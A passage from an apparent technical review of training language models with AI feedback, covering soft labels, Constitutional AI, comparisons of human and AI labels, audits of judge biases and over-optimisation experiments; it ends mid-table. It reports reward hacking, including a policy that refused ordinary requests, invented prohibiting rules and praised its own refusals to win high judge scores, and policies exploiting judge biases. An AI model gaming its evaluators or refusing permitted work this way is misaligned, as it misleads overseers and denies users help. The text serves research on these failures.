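If the two log-probabilities are −0.6 and −1.0, the probabilities are 0.55 and 0.37, which normalize to 0.6 for the first response and 0.4 for the second. This pair of numbers is a *soft label*, whereas a *hard label* would record only that the first response was preferred.

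The reward model gives the two responses separate scores, $r_1$ and $r_2$, and training minimises

$$-P\log\sigma(r_1-r_2) - (1-P)\log\sigma(r_2-r_1)$$

This loss is lowest when $\sigma(r_1-r_2)=P$, that is, when $r_1-r_2$ equals the difference between the two verdict log-probabilities, 0.4 in this example. The reward model thus learns to reproduce that difference even though it scores each response separately. With a hard label, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the scores grows, so a narrow verdict pushes the scores apart as strongly as a clear one.

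### Constitutional AI

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic used labels from a language model to train a harmless assistant without human labels for harm. They first had a model criticise and rewrite its own replies to harmful requests, then fine-tuned a model on the rewritten replies. The fine-tuned model wrote two responses to each of 182,831 harmful prompts. A separate feedback model was given each pair as a multiple-choice question with options (A) and (B), together with a principle drawn at random from a list of 16, such as choosing the response that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely give. The rescaled probabilities of (A) and (B) became the soft label used to train a reward model. The reward model also trained on 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, so the AI labels replaced only part of the human labelling.

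Soft labels gave much better results than hard ones. Bai and colleagues suspect this is because the probabilities were fairly well *calibrated*, meaning that options given a probability of 70% were right about 70% of the time. They checked the calibration on comparison questions that Anthropic researchers had written and answered.

The feedback model was poorly calibrated when it wrote out its reasoning first. The reasoning usually stated which response was better, so the verdict that followed had a probability close to 0 or 1, and the trained policy gave more extreme responses. Limiting the probabilities to 20–80% helped slightly, and limiting them to 40–60% helped more. A 99% label corresponds to a score gap of 4.6, compared with only 0.41 for a 60% label. The tighter limit also discards most of the information about confidence, because every verdict above 60% gets the same label.

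Crowdworkers then chatted with the trained models and compared their replies. At a given level of helpfulness, the policies trained on AI labels were more harmless than the ones trained entirely on human labels. However, the policies also differed in their starting models. The AI-feedback policies started from the model trained on rewritten replies, and the human-feedback policies started from a plain pretrained model.

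The instructions to crowdworkers had also changed. Those who labelled the training data chose the less harmful reply, which was often evasive. Those who tested the finished models were told to prefer a thoughtful reply to an evasive one if both were equally harmless. The policy trained on human labels therefore scored lower for evasiveness it had learned from those labels. AI labels have a practical advantage here because a developer who changes the goal can edit the principles and relabel the data by machine.

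### Human raters compare the two kinds of feedback

Lee and colleagues at Google made a more direct comparison by training some policies with human labels and others with AI labels, using the same tasks and method. PaLM 2 L, the largest of three sizes of a 2023 model, produced the AI labels. The policies and reward models were PaLM 2 XS, the smallest size.

AI judges can favour a response because of its position. To reduce this bias, the program ran each comparison twice, swapping the order of the responses, and averaged the results. Suppose the judge gives response A a probability of 0.9 when A comes first and 0.3 when it comes second. The average is 0.6, a mild preference for A. Without averaging, the label would depend mostly on the order. PaLM 2 L chose the same position both times in 18% of pairs, and PaLM 2 XS in 56%. In those cases, PaLM 2 L usually favoured the first position, while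 PaLM 2 XS nearly always favoured the second.

With the best prompt for each task, the large judge agreed with human labels on 78.0% of summary pairs, 69.1% of helpfulness pairs and 72.1% of harmlessness pairs. In an earlier study, people agreed with one another on 73–77% of such summary comparisons. Comparing the two summary results makes the judge look better than it was, because its test included only pairs on which the human annotator had been confident. Choosing the prompts also required a few thousand human labels per task.

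Asking the model to reason before giving its verdict usually raised its agreement with humans slightly. Averaging the verdicts from 16 separately sampled chains of reasoning lowered agreement on summaries, to as little as 72.8%, but Bai and colleagues had found a small gain from averaging five.

People then ranked responses from the finished policies without knowing which policy had written them. In the table, figures in parentheses are estimates for responses of equal length, because raters may favour longer ones. The supervised model is the policy before reinforcement learning.

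| Human preference | Summarisation | Helpful dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| AI-label policy over supervised model | 71% (59%) | 63% (61%) |
| Human-label policy over supervised model | 73% (61%) | 64% (61%) |
| AI-label policy over human-label policy | 50% (47%) | 52% (50%) |

AI and human labels were about equally useful on both tasks. For harmlessness, raters judged each response separately and called 88% of responses from the policy trained on AI labels harmless, compared with 76% for the one trained on human labels and 64% for the supervised model.

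The result is surprising because reward models trained on human labels were better at predicting human preferences. They were right on 79.3% of new summary pairs, compared with 74.2% for those trained on AI labels. For helpfulness, the figures were 76.0% and 67.8%. As in the earlier tests of likelihood scores, accuracy on fixed pairs was a poor predictor of the result of training. In another experiment, Lee and colleagues trained two summarisation policies on AI labels made with different prompts. Raters preferred one policy's summaries 59% of the time, although its reward model was less accurate (74.2% against 77.9%).

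PaLM 2 XS was a weak judge, agreeing with human labels on only 62.7% of summary pairs, yet raters preferred the policy trained on its labels to the supervised model 68% of the time. The figure for the large judge's policy was 71%, but the difference was not statistically significant and disappeared after the length correction. Many of the small judge's errors were probably inconsistent and so partly cancelled out over tens of thousands of pairs. A reward model trained on the small judge's labels agreed with people 66.4% of the time, more often than the judge itself, though on a different set of pairs.

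Direct RLAIF uses the judge's average rating from 1 to 10 as the reward, without a reward model. With PaLM 2 XS as the judge, raters preferred the resulting summaries to the supervised model's 74% of the time. They preferred them to summaries from the policy trained through a reward model 60% of the time (56% at equal length). Lee and colleagues suggest that a reward model loses some of the judge's information, as well as becoming outdated.

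The direct version also rates one response at a time, which avoids order effects and may itself be an advantage. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) compared rating responses individually with asking the judge to compare pairs, on summaries and on helpful and harmless dialogue. Choosing the response with the higher individual rating agreed with human labels more often.

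### What equal ratings can hide

Two policies with equal average ratings can fail in different ways, and the design of the human evaluation made some failures hard to see. For each policy, Lee and colleagues picked four high-reward versions from different points in training, then chose one to evaluate using an AI judge's comparisons and their own reading of a dozen responses. If a policy had deteriorated late in training, raters would probably have seen an earlier version. The evaluation therefore compares well-chosen stopping points and provides little evidence about the effects of longer training.

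The policies had also learned to end summaries with extra full stops and spaces, possibly because the reward models scored such endings higher. A program removed these before the raters saw the text. This makes the comparison of content fairer, but it hides a sign that the policies were exploiting their rewards.

Other faults were visible but easy to miss. In one example, the human-label policy gave the poster's age as 20, which the post never mentioned. The AI-label policy sometimes wrote run-on sentences or added a question the poster had not asked. One of its summaries gives the price of a used gaming computer the poster bought as 7,000 kr, but in the post the computer cost 5,000 kr and a monitor about 2,000 kr. A rater would have noticed this only by checking the numbers. In a closer evaluation of 70 examples, raters found no significant difference in accuracy, coverage or coherence,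 but a sample that small could have revealed only a large difference.

Rare errors hardly affect a preference rate. Suppose two policies are otherwise equal, but one gives dangerous advice in 0.5% of its responses and the other in 0.1%. Even if raters catch every case and always prefer the other response, the worse policy still wins 49.8% of comparisons, which would look like a tie.

Raters without specialist knowledge cannot spot some errors, such as a wrong drug dose in a fluent reply. For fields such as medicine and law, Lee and colleagues recommend treating the preferences of trained human experts as the gold standard.

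### Copying the judge's answers instead

A strong judge model can also write good answers, and a smaller model could simply train on those. *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma, Keh et al., NeurIPS 2024) tested whether AI feedback is better than this simpler method.

Many open models at the time were first trained on answers from GPT-3.5 and then on preference labels from the stronger GPT-4. Sharma and colleagues reproduced this procedure with several base models. They used 10% of the prompts for supervised training and the rest for DPO on AI-labelled pairs. For most of the base models, the procedure raised the win rate by more than ten points over training on GPT-3.5's answers alone. But supervised training on GPT-4's answers to the same prompts did as well or better for every base model. When GPT-4 also wrote the answers for the supervised stage,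 its feedback added little or nothing. The results were similar with Claude in place of GPT-4.

Most of the apparent benefit of AI feedback therefore came from using a weak model to write the answers and a strong one to judge them. The comparison was even biased towards AI feedback, since the same model labelled the training pairs and judged the final test.

Sharma and colleagues illustrate a possible reason for the failure of feedback with a simulation of 100 responses ranked from worst to best. The strong teacher's responses are centred on about the 80th percentile and the student's on about the 40th. Supervised training on the teacher's responses brings the student close to the 80th percentile. Feedback on the student's own responses improves the student but leaves it well below the teacher, because the labelled pairs contain hardly any responses as good as the teacher's. In the real experiments,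 unlike the simulation, each pair included an answer from the teacher. The simulation therefore explains the failure best when that teacher was GPT-3.5.

Base models also differed in how much they gained from feedback. Llama 7B, an early open model, reached a win rate of 45.0% after training on preferences between its own responses, and Mistral 7B reached 71.1%. Training each model on preferences between the other's responses gave win rates of 47.6% for Llama and 68.5% for Mistral. The choice of base model thus affected the win rate far more than which model's responses the judge had compared.

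These findings don't establish whether AI labels can replace human ones, because the study used no human labels or human raters. Sharma and colleagues warn against applying the result to human feedback. People find it easier to compare two answers than to write an excellent one, so human preferences can teach a model to write better answers than the ones people wrote for it. A language model, however, may need more compute to read two long answers than to write one.

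A stronger teacher cannot explain all of Lee and colleagues' gains. In their direct experiment on helpful dialogue, the judge and the starting policy were the same model. Raters still preferred the policy trained on that model's ratings to the starting one 66% of the time.

### Human, AI and hybrid labels since 2025

The judges in these three studies are now several generations old. In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) compared human labels with labels from the newer GPT-4o and with mixtures of the two. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model with DPO on each set of labels. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then judged the trained models' responses against those of the supervised starting model on 4,000 prompts per task.

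| Labels used in training | Win rate, helpful and harmless dialogue | Win rate, summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| Human, as collected | 51.0% | 59.4% |
| Human, after automatic correction | 55.7% | 60.2% |
| GPT-4o, plus 6–7% human labels at random | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, plus 6–7% human labels on doubtful pairs | 58.1% | 62.3% |

The paper's main comparison uses corrected human labels. To make them, Xu and colleagues trained a reward model on the original human labels and reversed every label that didn't match its predictions, 25% of the dialogue labels and 20% of the summary labels. With the original labels, the advantage over GPT-4o shrinks to 1.8 points for dialogue and 0.2 for summaries, which could easily be chance. That is again close to parity, although on dialogue neither set of labels improved the model much.

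The targeted mixture starts with a reward model trained on GPT-4o's labels. If this model scores the response GPT-4o preferred only slightly higher than the other, or lower, the label is probably wrong or the pair is hard to judge. People label a selection of these pairs, and the process repeats with a new reward model. Accuracy on dialogue was about 75% after five rounds without human labels, compared with 87.7% with them, so the gain did not come from repeated filtering alone. However, a reward model had corrected both the human labels and the labels used to measure accuracy, so part of the mixture's success may reflect agreement with that model.

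Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, built a reward model from human and AI labels and measured its average benchmark score. Adding preference pairs filtered only by AI judges raised the score by 0.1 points, while human curation raised it by 2.3. Showing the AI judges similar pairs that people had already labelled raised the score by 0.9 points over using the judges alone.

A second experiment varied how people labeled responses. When they saw only the conversation and the two responses, their labels raised the score by 0.4 points, which is within the variation that the data alone might cause. The gain rose to 1.1 when they also had AI-written notes on what to look for. It reached 3.2 with a full checking procedure that also allowed search engines and AI assistants and required people to run code. Quick human opinions were thus hardly more useful than AI labels, and most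 of the advantage came from checking. The experiment did not test an AI judge with the same tools.

*Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025), a survey, describes human feedback as "high-noise, low-bias" and AI feedback as low-noise and high-bias. If each person independently picks the better response 70% of the time, a majority vote of 11 people is right about 92% of the time. But asking an AI judge 11 times doesn't help if it consistently picks the worse response because it is longer. More AI labels therefore remove random errors but not systematic ones, and adding a few human labels may not correct the systematic errors. When Lee and colleagues trained a summarisation reward model on both human and AI labels, the policy did no better than with human labels alone.

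Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, use the human labels to estimate the judge's errors instead. Their method computes the training loss with AI labels on all the data and corrects it using the pairs that have both kinds of label:

$$L = L_{\text{AI}} - \big(L^{\text{both}}_{\text{AI}} - L^{\text{both}}_{\text{human}}\big)$$

Suppose the judge scores long answers too highly, so a wordy policy's loss on the human-labeled pairs is 0.10 lower with AI labels than with human ones. The correction adds 0.10 to that policy's overall loss, which removes the unfair advantage. If the human-labeled pairs came from a different model, the method also reweights them to resemble the rest of the data.

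In the main experiments, the "AI" labels were human labels with 40% reversed at random, and the method had the true labels for 20% of the pairs. On dialogue, the win rate against the dataset's preferred responses was 55.3% when all labels were treated alike, 67.1% with the correction, and 68.0% with training on all the true labels. But random reversals are noise, not the kind of bias the method is designed to remove. On average, reversing a fully confident label 40% of the time has the same effect as the 60% limit that Bai and colleagues imposed deliberately.

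Xia and colleagues also tried labels from a real judge, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, and used a 30-billion-parameter model in place of people. The two models agreed on 62% of pairs. The correction raised the win rate from 72.3% to 79.1%, compared with 83.7% when the larger model labelled everything. This closed about 60% of the gap, compared with 92% when the errors were random. The two experiments used different response pairs and evaluators, but the lower percentage may mean that a real judge's errors are harder to correct from a small sample.

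## Audits of bias in AI judges

Auditors look for systematic errors in AI judges by comparing their verdicts on fixed texts with human ratings, test results or other judges' verdicts, without training any model on the verdicts.

The main question is whether a judge that outputs only a verdict still favours text to which it assigns high probability, a tendency called *familiarity bias*. This bias might explain *self-preference*, a judge's tendency to rate its own outputs above equally good outputs from others, since models usually assign high probability to their own text. Another possible cause is *self-recognition*, the judge's ability to tell its own text from other text.

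### Early evidence

In *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024) had GPT-4 rate machine-written summaries that experts had already rated, 16 for each of 100 news articles. The table shows the average perplexity of the summaries that received each coherence rating, and of the articles they summarised.

| Coherence rating | Summary perplexity, rated by GPT-4 | Summary perplexity, rated by experts | Article perplexity, rated by GPT-4 | Article perplexity, rated by experts |
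|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.15 | 6.80 | 8.32 | 7.67 |
| 3 | 7.60 | 6.58 | 8.09 | 7.73 |
| 4 | 6.44 | 6.37 | 7.72 | 7.81 |
| 5 | 5.34 | 6.36 | 6.51 | 7.63 |

Summaries that GPT-4 rated 5 had an average perplexity 2.81 lower than those it rated 2. For the experts' ratings, the difference was only 0.44. GPT-4 also gave higher ratings to summaries of predictable articles. The experts did not, so their ratings give no evidence that such articles are easier to summarise well.

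The perplexities came from an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, so they only approximate how familiar the text was to GPT-4. The averages also depend on how each rater uses the scale. If GPT-4 gives a 5 to only a few summaries and experts give it to most, GPT-4's group of 5s will look more extreme even if both respond equally to predictability.

*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2025) compared the verdicts of eight AI judges with human verdicts on pairs of chatbot responses. When people preferred GPT-4's response to another model's, GPT-4 agreed 94.5% of the time. When people preferred the other response, it agreed only 42.5% of the time. The difference, 0.520, was GPT-4's self-preference score, the highest of the eight judges.

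Wataoka and colleagues grouped pairs of responses by the difference in perplexity between the two. Four of six open models favoured the lower-perplexity response more strongly than people did. For these four, the pattern was about the same whether or not the judge had written one of the responses. Several Llama models, tested only on other models' text, were also influenced by perplexity more than people were. The researchers concluded that self-preference is essentially a preference for low-perplexity text.

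That conclusion went beyond the evidence. The researchers could not obtain perplexities from GPT-4, the judge with the strongest self-preference. One of the four open models, oasst-pythia-12b, also had a slightly negative self-preference score, even though it assigned lower perplexity to its own text than to other text.

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on summaries of 500 articles to recognize which of two summaries they had written. Both models became more than 90% accurate. When asked which summary was better, they also chose their own more often, and self-preference rose roughly linearly with self-recognition.

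Models fine-tuned on unrelated tasks, such as comparing length or counting vowels, showed the same relationship between recognizing their own summaries and preferring them. Judges rated the fine-tuned models' new summaries no better than the old ones, so improved writing did not explain the result. Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that the correlation does not prove that recognition causes preference. For example, the training may have taught the models to choose their own summary even when asked about quality.

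### Replacing the judge's answer with an equally bad one

A judge that failed a mathematics problem may also be unable to tell which of two solutions is correct, so it can choose its own wrong answer without favouring itself. Earlier studies that counted such choices as self-preference therefore included ordinary mistakes.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, separate a judge's preference for its own answers from a general tendency to choose wrong ones. They record the probability that the judge votes for its own wrong answer over a better one, then replace its answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and ask again. If the judge votes for its own answer with 54% probability and for the substitute with 34%, its self-preference is 20 percentage points. For open-ended tasks, they mostly relied on other AI models to decide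 which answers were worse.

Applying this control to the experiments of four earlier studies, with 37,448 comparisons in total, reduced measured self-preference by 89.6% on average. The effect lost statistical significance in half the experiments, and 44% showed no self-preference or a negative amount.

| Judge and task | Chance of choosing its own worse answer | Excess over the substitute |
|---|---|---|
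| Llama 3.2 3B, mathematics | 30.6% | −5.1 points |
| Qwen2.5 72B, mathematics | 54.1% | +20.0 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B, multiple-choice questions | 35.5% | +0.3 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B, multiple-choice questions | 65.4% | +23.3 points |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B, general instructions | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| Qwen2.5 32B, general instructions | 22.3% | +11.9 points |
| GPT-4, news summaries | 49.2% | −17.8 points |

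Small and large judges differed in ways the average does not show. The smallest Qwen judge was close to guessing on general instructions, so its self-preference on the older measure was almost 50%. The 32-billion-parameter version chose its own worse answers far less often, but more than half of that remaining tendency was specific to its own text. Some results for large models are based on few cases, such as 20 mathematics problems for Qwen2.5 72B.

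On the two sets of news articles that Panickssery and colleagues used, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave their own worse summaries 18 to 23 points less support than the substitutes. This result undermines the claim that these models favoured their own summaries before fine-tuning. The comparison does not test whether teaching a model to recognise its own text increases its self-preference.

Roytburg and colleagues' control shows that the 89.6% share does not depend on who wrote the answer. They attribute this share to the judge's uncertainty, but a judge that confidently shares another model's misconception would produce the same result.

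The control also leaves familiarity bias largely untested. If a judge favours predictable text, and its own wrong answer and the substitute are equally predictable, the bias raises both votes by the same amount and the subtraction removes it. The corrected self-preference can therefore be zero even when the judge still favours text to which it assigns high probability.

### Comparing outputs with similar perplexity

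*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) examined judges that read one output at a time and decide whether it meets a specific criterion. For the programming problems in LiveCodeBench, each criterion was a test that the program should pass. The correct verdict came from running the program, so neither taste nor human error could affect it.

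One audit measured how often a judge said a program had passed a test that it had actually failed, then divided the rate for the judge's own programs by the rate for unrelated models' programs. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. GPT-5 wrongly passed 38.0% of its own failures and 1.9% of unrelated models' failures, a ratio of about 20. The ratio was 1.78 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 1.03 for Gemma 3 27B.

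Mistakes in a strong model's programs may simply be harder to spot. Pombal and colleagues therefore compared GPT-5 with three other strong models using only tests that both programs had failed. GPT-5's ratio was still between 5.5 and 12.3. However, this control doesn't ensure that both programs made the same mistakes. GPT-5 may have misread a problem when writing the program and again when checking it, which would be a repeated error rather than a bias toward its own style.

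To test familiarity, they sorted all the outputs by perplexity under each judge and divided them into four equal groups. If perplexity fully explained self-preference, judges should overrate their own and other models' outputs equally within a group, and the ratio should be 1. They also asked each judge whether it had written each output. These tests covered nine open models, because the necessary probabilities are not available for the others.

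| Benchmark | Ratio in the lowest-perplexity quarter | Ratio for own outputs recognised as own | Ratio for own outputs not recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench, programs | 1.48 | 1.88 | 0.72 |
| HealthBench, medical advice | 1.03 | 1.01 | 0.78 |
| IFEval, following instructions | 0.94 | 1.16 | 1.09 |

Self-preference on programs therefore remained under this control, although the 95% confidence interval for the 1.48 runs from 1.10 to 2.61. On the other two benchmarks, the judges showed little or no self-preference in the lowest-perplexity group. The higher groups contained too few of the judges' own outputs for reliable comparisons. A group containing a quarter of all outputs is also broad, so the judges' own outputs may still have been more predictable than the others in it.

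These results are compatible with the large reduction that Roytburg and colleagues found. The highest ratios came from GPT-5 and GPT-oss-120B, which Roytburg and colleagues did not use as judges, while several smaller open judges had ratios close to 1. The recognition results also fit the link that Panickssery and colleagues proposed, at least for programs, but they too are correlations. For example, a judge may recognise a program because it contains the judge's usual mistake.

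### Does a verdict still depend on likelihood?

The most direct test, *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), recorded verdicts and likelihoods separately. It used four families of open models (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5). One judge from each family compared pairs of responses from all four families on 194 prompts, in both orders, giving 9,312 verdicts. The responses included text from another model in the judge's family, but none from the judge itself.

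A Qwen judge may often choose Qwen's responses because they are the strongest. Awuni and colleagues therefore compared different judges on the same responses. Qwen's responses received 62.0% of the available support from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the other three. All four model families showed such a gap, and the overall estimate was 6.7 points.

The researchers then ran the first 400 characters of each response through the judge and calculated the mean log-probability per token. It was −0.69 for responses from the judge's own family and −1.38 for the rest (perplexities of about 2 and 4). They used a regression to compare this likelihood with the verdicts, holding estimated quality, style and length constant.

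Responses with a likelihood advantage received more support. Raising that advantage by one standard deviation would move an even verdict to an estimated 53.6% in favour of the likelier response. Belonging to the judge's family multiplied a response's odds of support by about 1.35. Including likelihood in the regression lowered that multiplier to about 1.12, reducing the family effect by 61%.

These judges favoured text that was likely under their own distribution, even though they output only a choice. The effect was modest, and the regression cannot prove that likelihood caused it, because likelier responses may have been better in ways the quality estimate missed. A check using human labels on 248 pairs did not weaken the family effect, but it did not cover the likelihood effect. A stronger test would vary how predictable a response is while keeping its quality the same.

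Perplexity also explains only a small part of a judge's verdicts. In *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), a 14-billion-parameter judge compared answers written in different languages. Its preference correlated with the difference in log-perplexity at about −0.3 to −0.4, so perplexity accounted for roughly 9–16% of the variation. At equal perplexity, the judge was still more likely to choose an English answer over a Chinese one.

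The early finding that judges tend to favour predictable text therefore holds as a correlation, but this tendency does not fully explain self-preference. A family effect remained after the likelihood adjustment, and judges still favoured their own programs after the perplexity control. Some judges do prefer their own output, but much of the self-preference measured in earlier studies was ordinary error.

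### Length, position and earlier scores

Current judges vary widely in *position bias*, a preference for the first or second response regardless of content. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges in *Reliability without Validity* and measured how far from 50% each judge's rate of choosing the first response was. The difference was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.3 for GPT-5.4 and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B.

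Swapping the order of the responses changes more verdicts when the comparison is harder. Among 16 of these judges, the median share of verdicts that changed was 9% on general chat questions and 17% on a more difficult benchmark. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), GPT-5.2 gave contradictory verdicts after a swap in 55.6% of pairs on one set of long texts.

Random mistakes alone cannot explain why a judge's verdict changes very often when the two responses are shown in the opposite order. If a judge independently picks its preferred response with probability $p$ each time, its two verdicts disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is never above one half. The Gemma judge that Awuni and colleagues tested gave conflicting verdicts on 78.8% of pairs, so it must often have chosen by position. Averaging over both orders, as in label collection, cancels a pure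 position effect, but it cannot recover a judgement of content that the judge did not make.

A judge that shows almost no *length bias* on one test can show it on another. Norman and colleagues found a correlation below 0.011 between extra length and winning for all 21 of their judges, including GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3 70B. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, GPT-4o-mini favoured longer responses 11.3 points more than people did, and Llama 3.3 70B favoured them 9.9 points more.

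Scores can also influence each other. When GPT-4 rated coherence and consistency in a single answer, Stureborg and colleagues found a correlation of 0.979 between the two scores, compared with 0.315 for human ratings. A reward that combined such scores would count nearly the same judgement twice.

### How a small bias could grow in training

*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) warns that a policy may learn to exploit its judge's biases, and Pombal and colleagues expect self-preference to speed this up. The steps below are inferred from how training works, and audits of fixed texts cannot confirm them.

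Suppose a policy writes four equally good responses to a prompt. The judge gives 0.72 to the two more predictable ones and 0.70 to the others. An audit would record a bias of only 0.02. But GRPO normalises rewards within each group of responses, which turns these scores into +1 and −1. The update is therefore as strong as if the judge's scores had been 0.90 and 0.20.

The policy becomes slightly more likely to write predictable text, and then it generates the next batch of responses. If each round raises the odds of a predictable response by 5%, even odds become about 130 to 1 after 100 rounds. Responses also differ in quality, usually by enough to outweigh the 0.02 bias in a single comparison. But if quality is unrelated to predictability, quality differences favour each kind of response about equally often, while the bias always favours the predictable kind.

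A KL penalty limits this growth. Suppose the starting model writes two equally good responses equally often, but the more predictable one gets a reward 0.02 higher. The ideal policy then writes the predictable one 1.2 times as often as the other with a penalty weight of $\beta = 0.1$, but 7.4 times as often with $\beta = 0.01$. Training can also produce text more predictable than anything in the audit, and the judge's bias may be larger or smaller on such text.

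The bias might also stop growing, because once all the responses to a prompt are equally familiar, familiarity no longer affects which one scores highest. If the best responses are unusual, the reward for quality could outweigh the bias. To find out which effect is stronger, researchers have to train a policy against the judge and measure the policy's quality with a separate gold standard.

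## Over-optimisation experiments with AI judges as the reward

An over-optimisation experiment needs both the reward the policy trains on and a gold standard, a more trusted score that is never used to reward the policy directly. At regular intervals, researchers have the policy answer a fixed set of test prompts and plot both scores. If both rise, training is working. If the reward keeps rising while the gold score falls, the policy is exploiting errors in the reward, which researchers call *reward hacking*.

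### How reward and quality come apart

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) established the usual form of this design in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters, because fitting the curves takes many measurements and human ratings would have cost too much. They had this model label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the labels. They optimised a policy against each small model and checked the results with the large one, using both reinforcement learning and best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest reward.

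Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one. The gold score $R$, measured from its starting value, followed a different curve for each method:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Each curve has its own $\alpha$, which sets the size of the early gains, and $\beta$, which sets how quickly errors in the reward reduce them. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = 2$ with a gain of 1 and returns to zero at $d = 4$. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the reinforcement-learning curve peaks at $d = 2.72$ with a gain of 1.36 and returns to zero at $d = 7.39$. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula from data on up to 1,000 samples per prompt, then tested it successfully on up to 60,000. The reinforcement-learning formula cannot hold near $d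 = 0$, where its slope is infinite.

Ordinary noise in the reward would not make the gold score fall. If the reward were the gold score plus independent noise, with both the score and the noise normally distributed, picking responses with higher rewards would still raise the average gold score, but by less than the average reward. If the score and the noise had equal variances, the gold score would rise half as much as the reward. The observed fall therefore requires something worse than ordinary noise, such as systematic errors that the policy can learn to exploit.

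Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so training could go further before it did harm. More preference data also helped, but *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* notes that Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for its effect. Larger policies gained less from training, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement-learning formula to results from methods that train no reward model, using GPT-4's judgments as the gold standard. The formula fitted much better than a quadratic curve in the KL divergence, but only about as well as a quadratic curve in $d$. The rise and fall in the gold-standard score is therefore better established than the exact formula.

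### Reasoning judges and a deceived gold standard

The judges in more recent experiments are language models that output a verdict. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used gpt-oss-120b, an open reasoning model, as the gold standard. It scored responses to general instructions from 0 to 9, and the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to predict those scores. Some of these judges gave a score directly, while others reasoned first. As in Lee and colleagues' direct RLAIF, the reward was the average of the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge assigned to each. The researchers trained three policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters on this reward for up to 1,200 steps.

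Most policies trained with direct judges eventually earned the maximum reward of 9. Their gold scores rose at first and then collapsed at every judge size, though larger judges delayed the collapse and raised the peak. With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the gold score kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. The 1.7-billion-parameter reasoning judge led to a higher peak than the direct judge of the same size, but the gold score still declined later.

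A judge's agreement with the gold standard on fixed responses did not predict these outcomes. In the table, 100 means perfect agreement.

| Judge | Agreement before policy training | Gold score during policy training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, direct | 87.8 | Collapsed |
| 14B, direct, with a grading guide for each prompt | 89.7 | Collapsed |
| 4B, reasoning, trained on scores only | 85.1 | Collapsed |
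| 8B, reasoning, trained on scores only | 86.0 | Collapsed |
| 4B, reasoning, trained on the gold standard's reasoning | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning, trained on the gold standard's reasoning | 89.3 | Kept rising |

The apparent success in the last two rows is misleading. Liu and colleagues inspected more than 100 responses from a Llama 3.1 8B policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge. In all of them, the policy refused an ordinary request, invented a rule that prohibited it, and praised its own refusal. The gold-standard judge gave these responses high scores, even though its instructions were to look for manipulation. Further changes to those instructions did not help.

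The trick also worked on a different judge, GPT-4.1, which preferred this policy's responses to Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90% of the time on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark. That score put the policy ahead of Gemini 2.5. A second policy, trained with a judge that compared responses in pairs, scored almost as high as OpenAI's o3 on both parts of the benchmark.

A gold standard can only reveal errors that it does not share with the training judge. The reasoning judges were trained on the gold standard's reasoning and may have picked up its weaknesses. If so, any response that fooled a reasoning judge would probably fool the gold standard too. Tasks with checkable answers avoid this problem because a program checks the answer, and persuasive wording cannot make it accept a wrong number.

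### Judge quality and the gap between judge and policy

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) say in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* that reward hacking gets worse when the judge is weaker than the policy. On this view, the gap in ability between the two models matters most. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) tested this against a simpler explanation, that hacking depends on how good the judge is, regardless of the policy.

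The policies were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, trained on GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems. The judge saw a problem and a solution but no reference answer, and the reward came from its probabilities for "Yes" and "No". The gold standard was whether the final number was correct. The table shows some of the 12 combinations. AUC is the chance that, before training, the judge scored a random correct solution above a random wrong one.

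| Judge | Policy | Judge's AUC | Answers accepted, start → step 150 | True accuracy, start → step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.5B | 0.76 | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.5B | 0.74 | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
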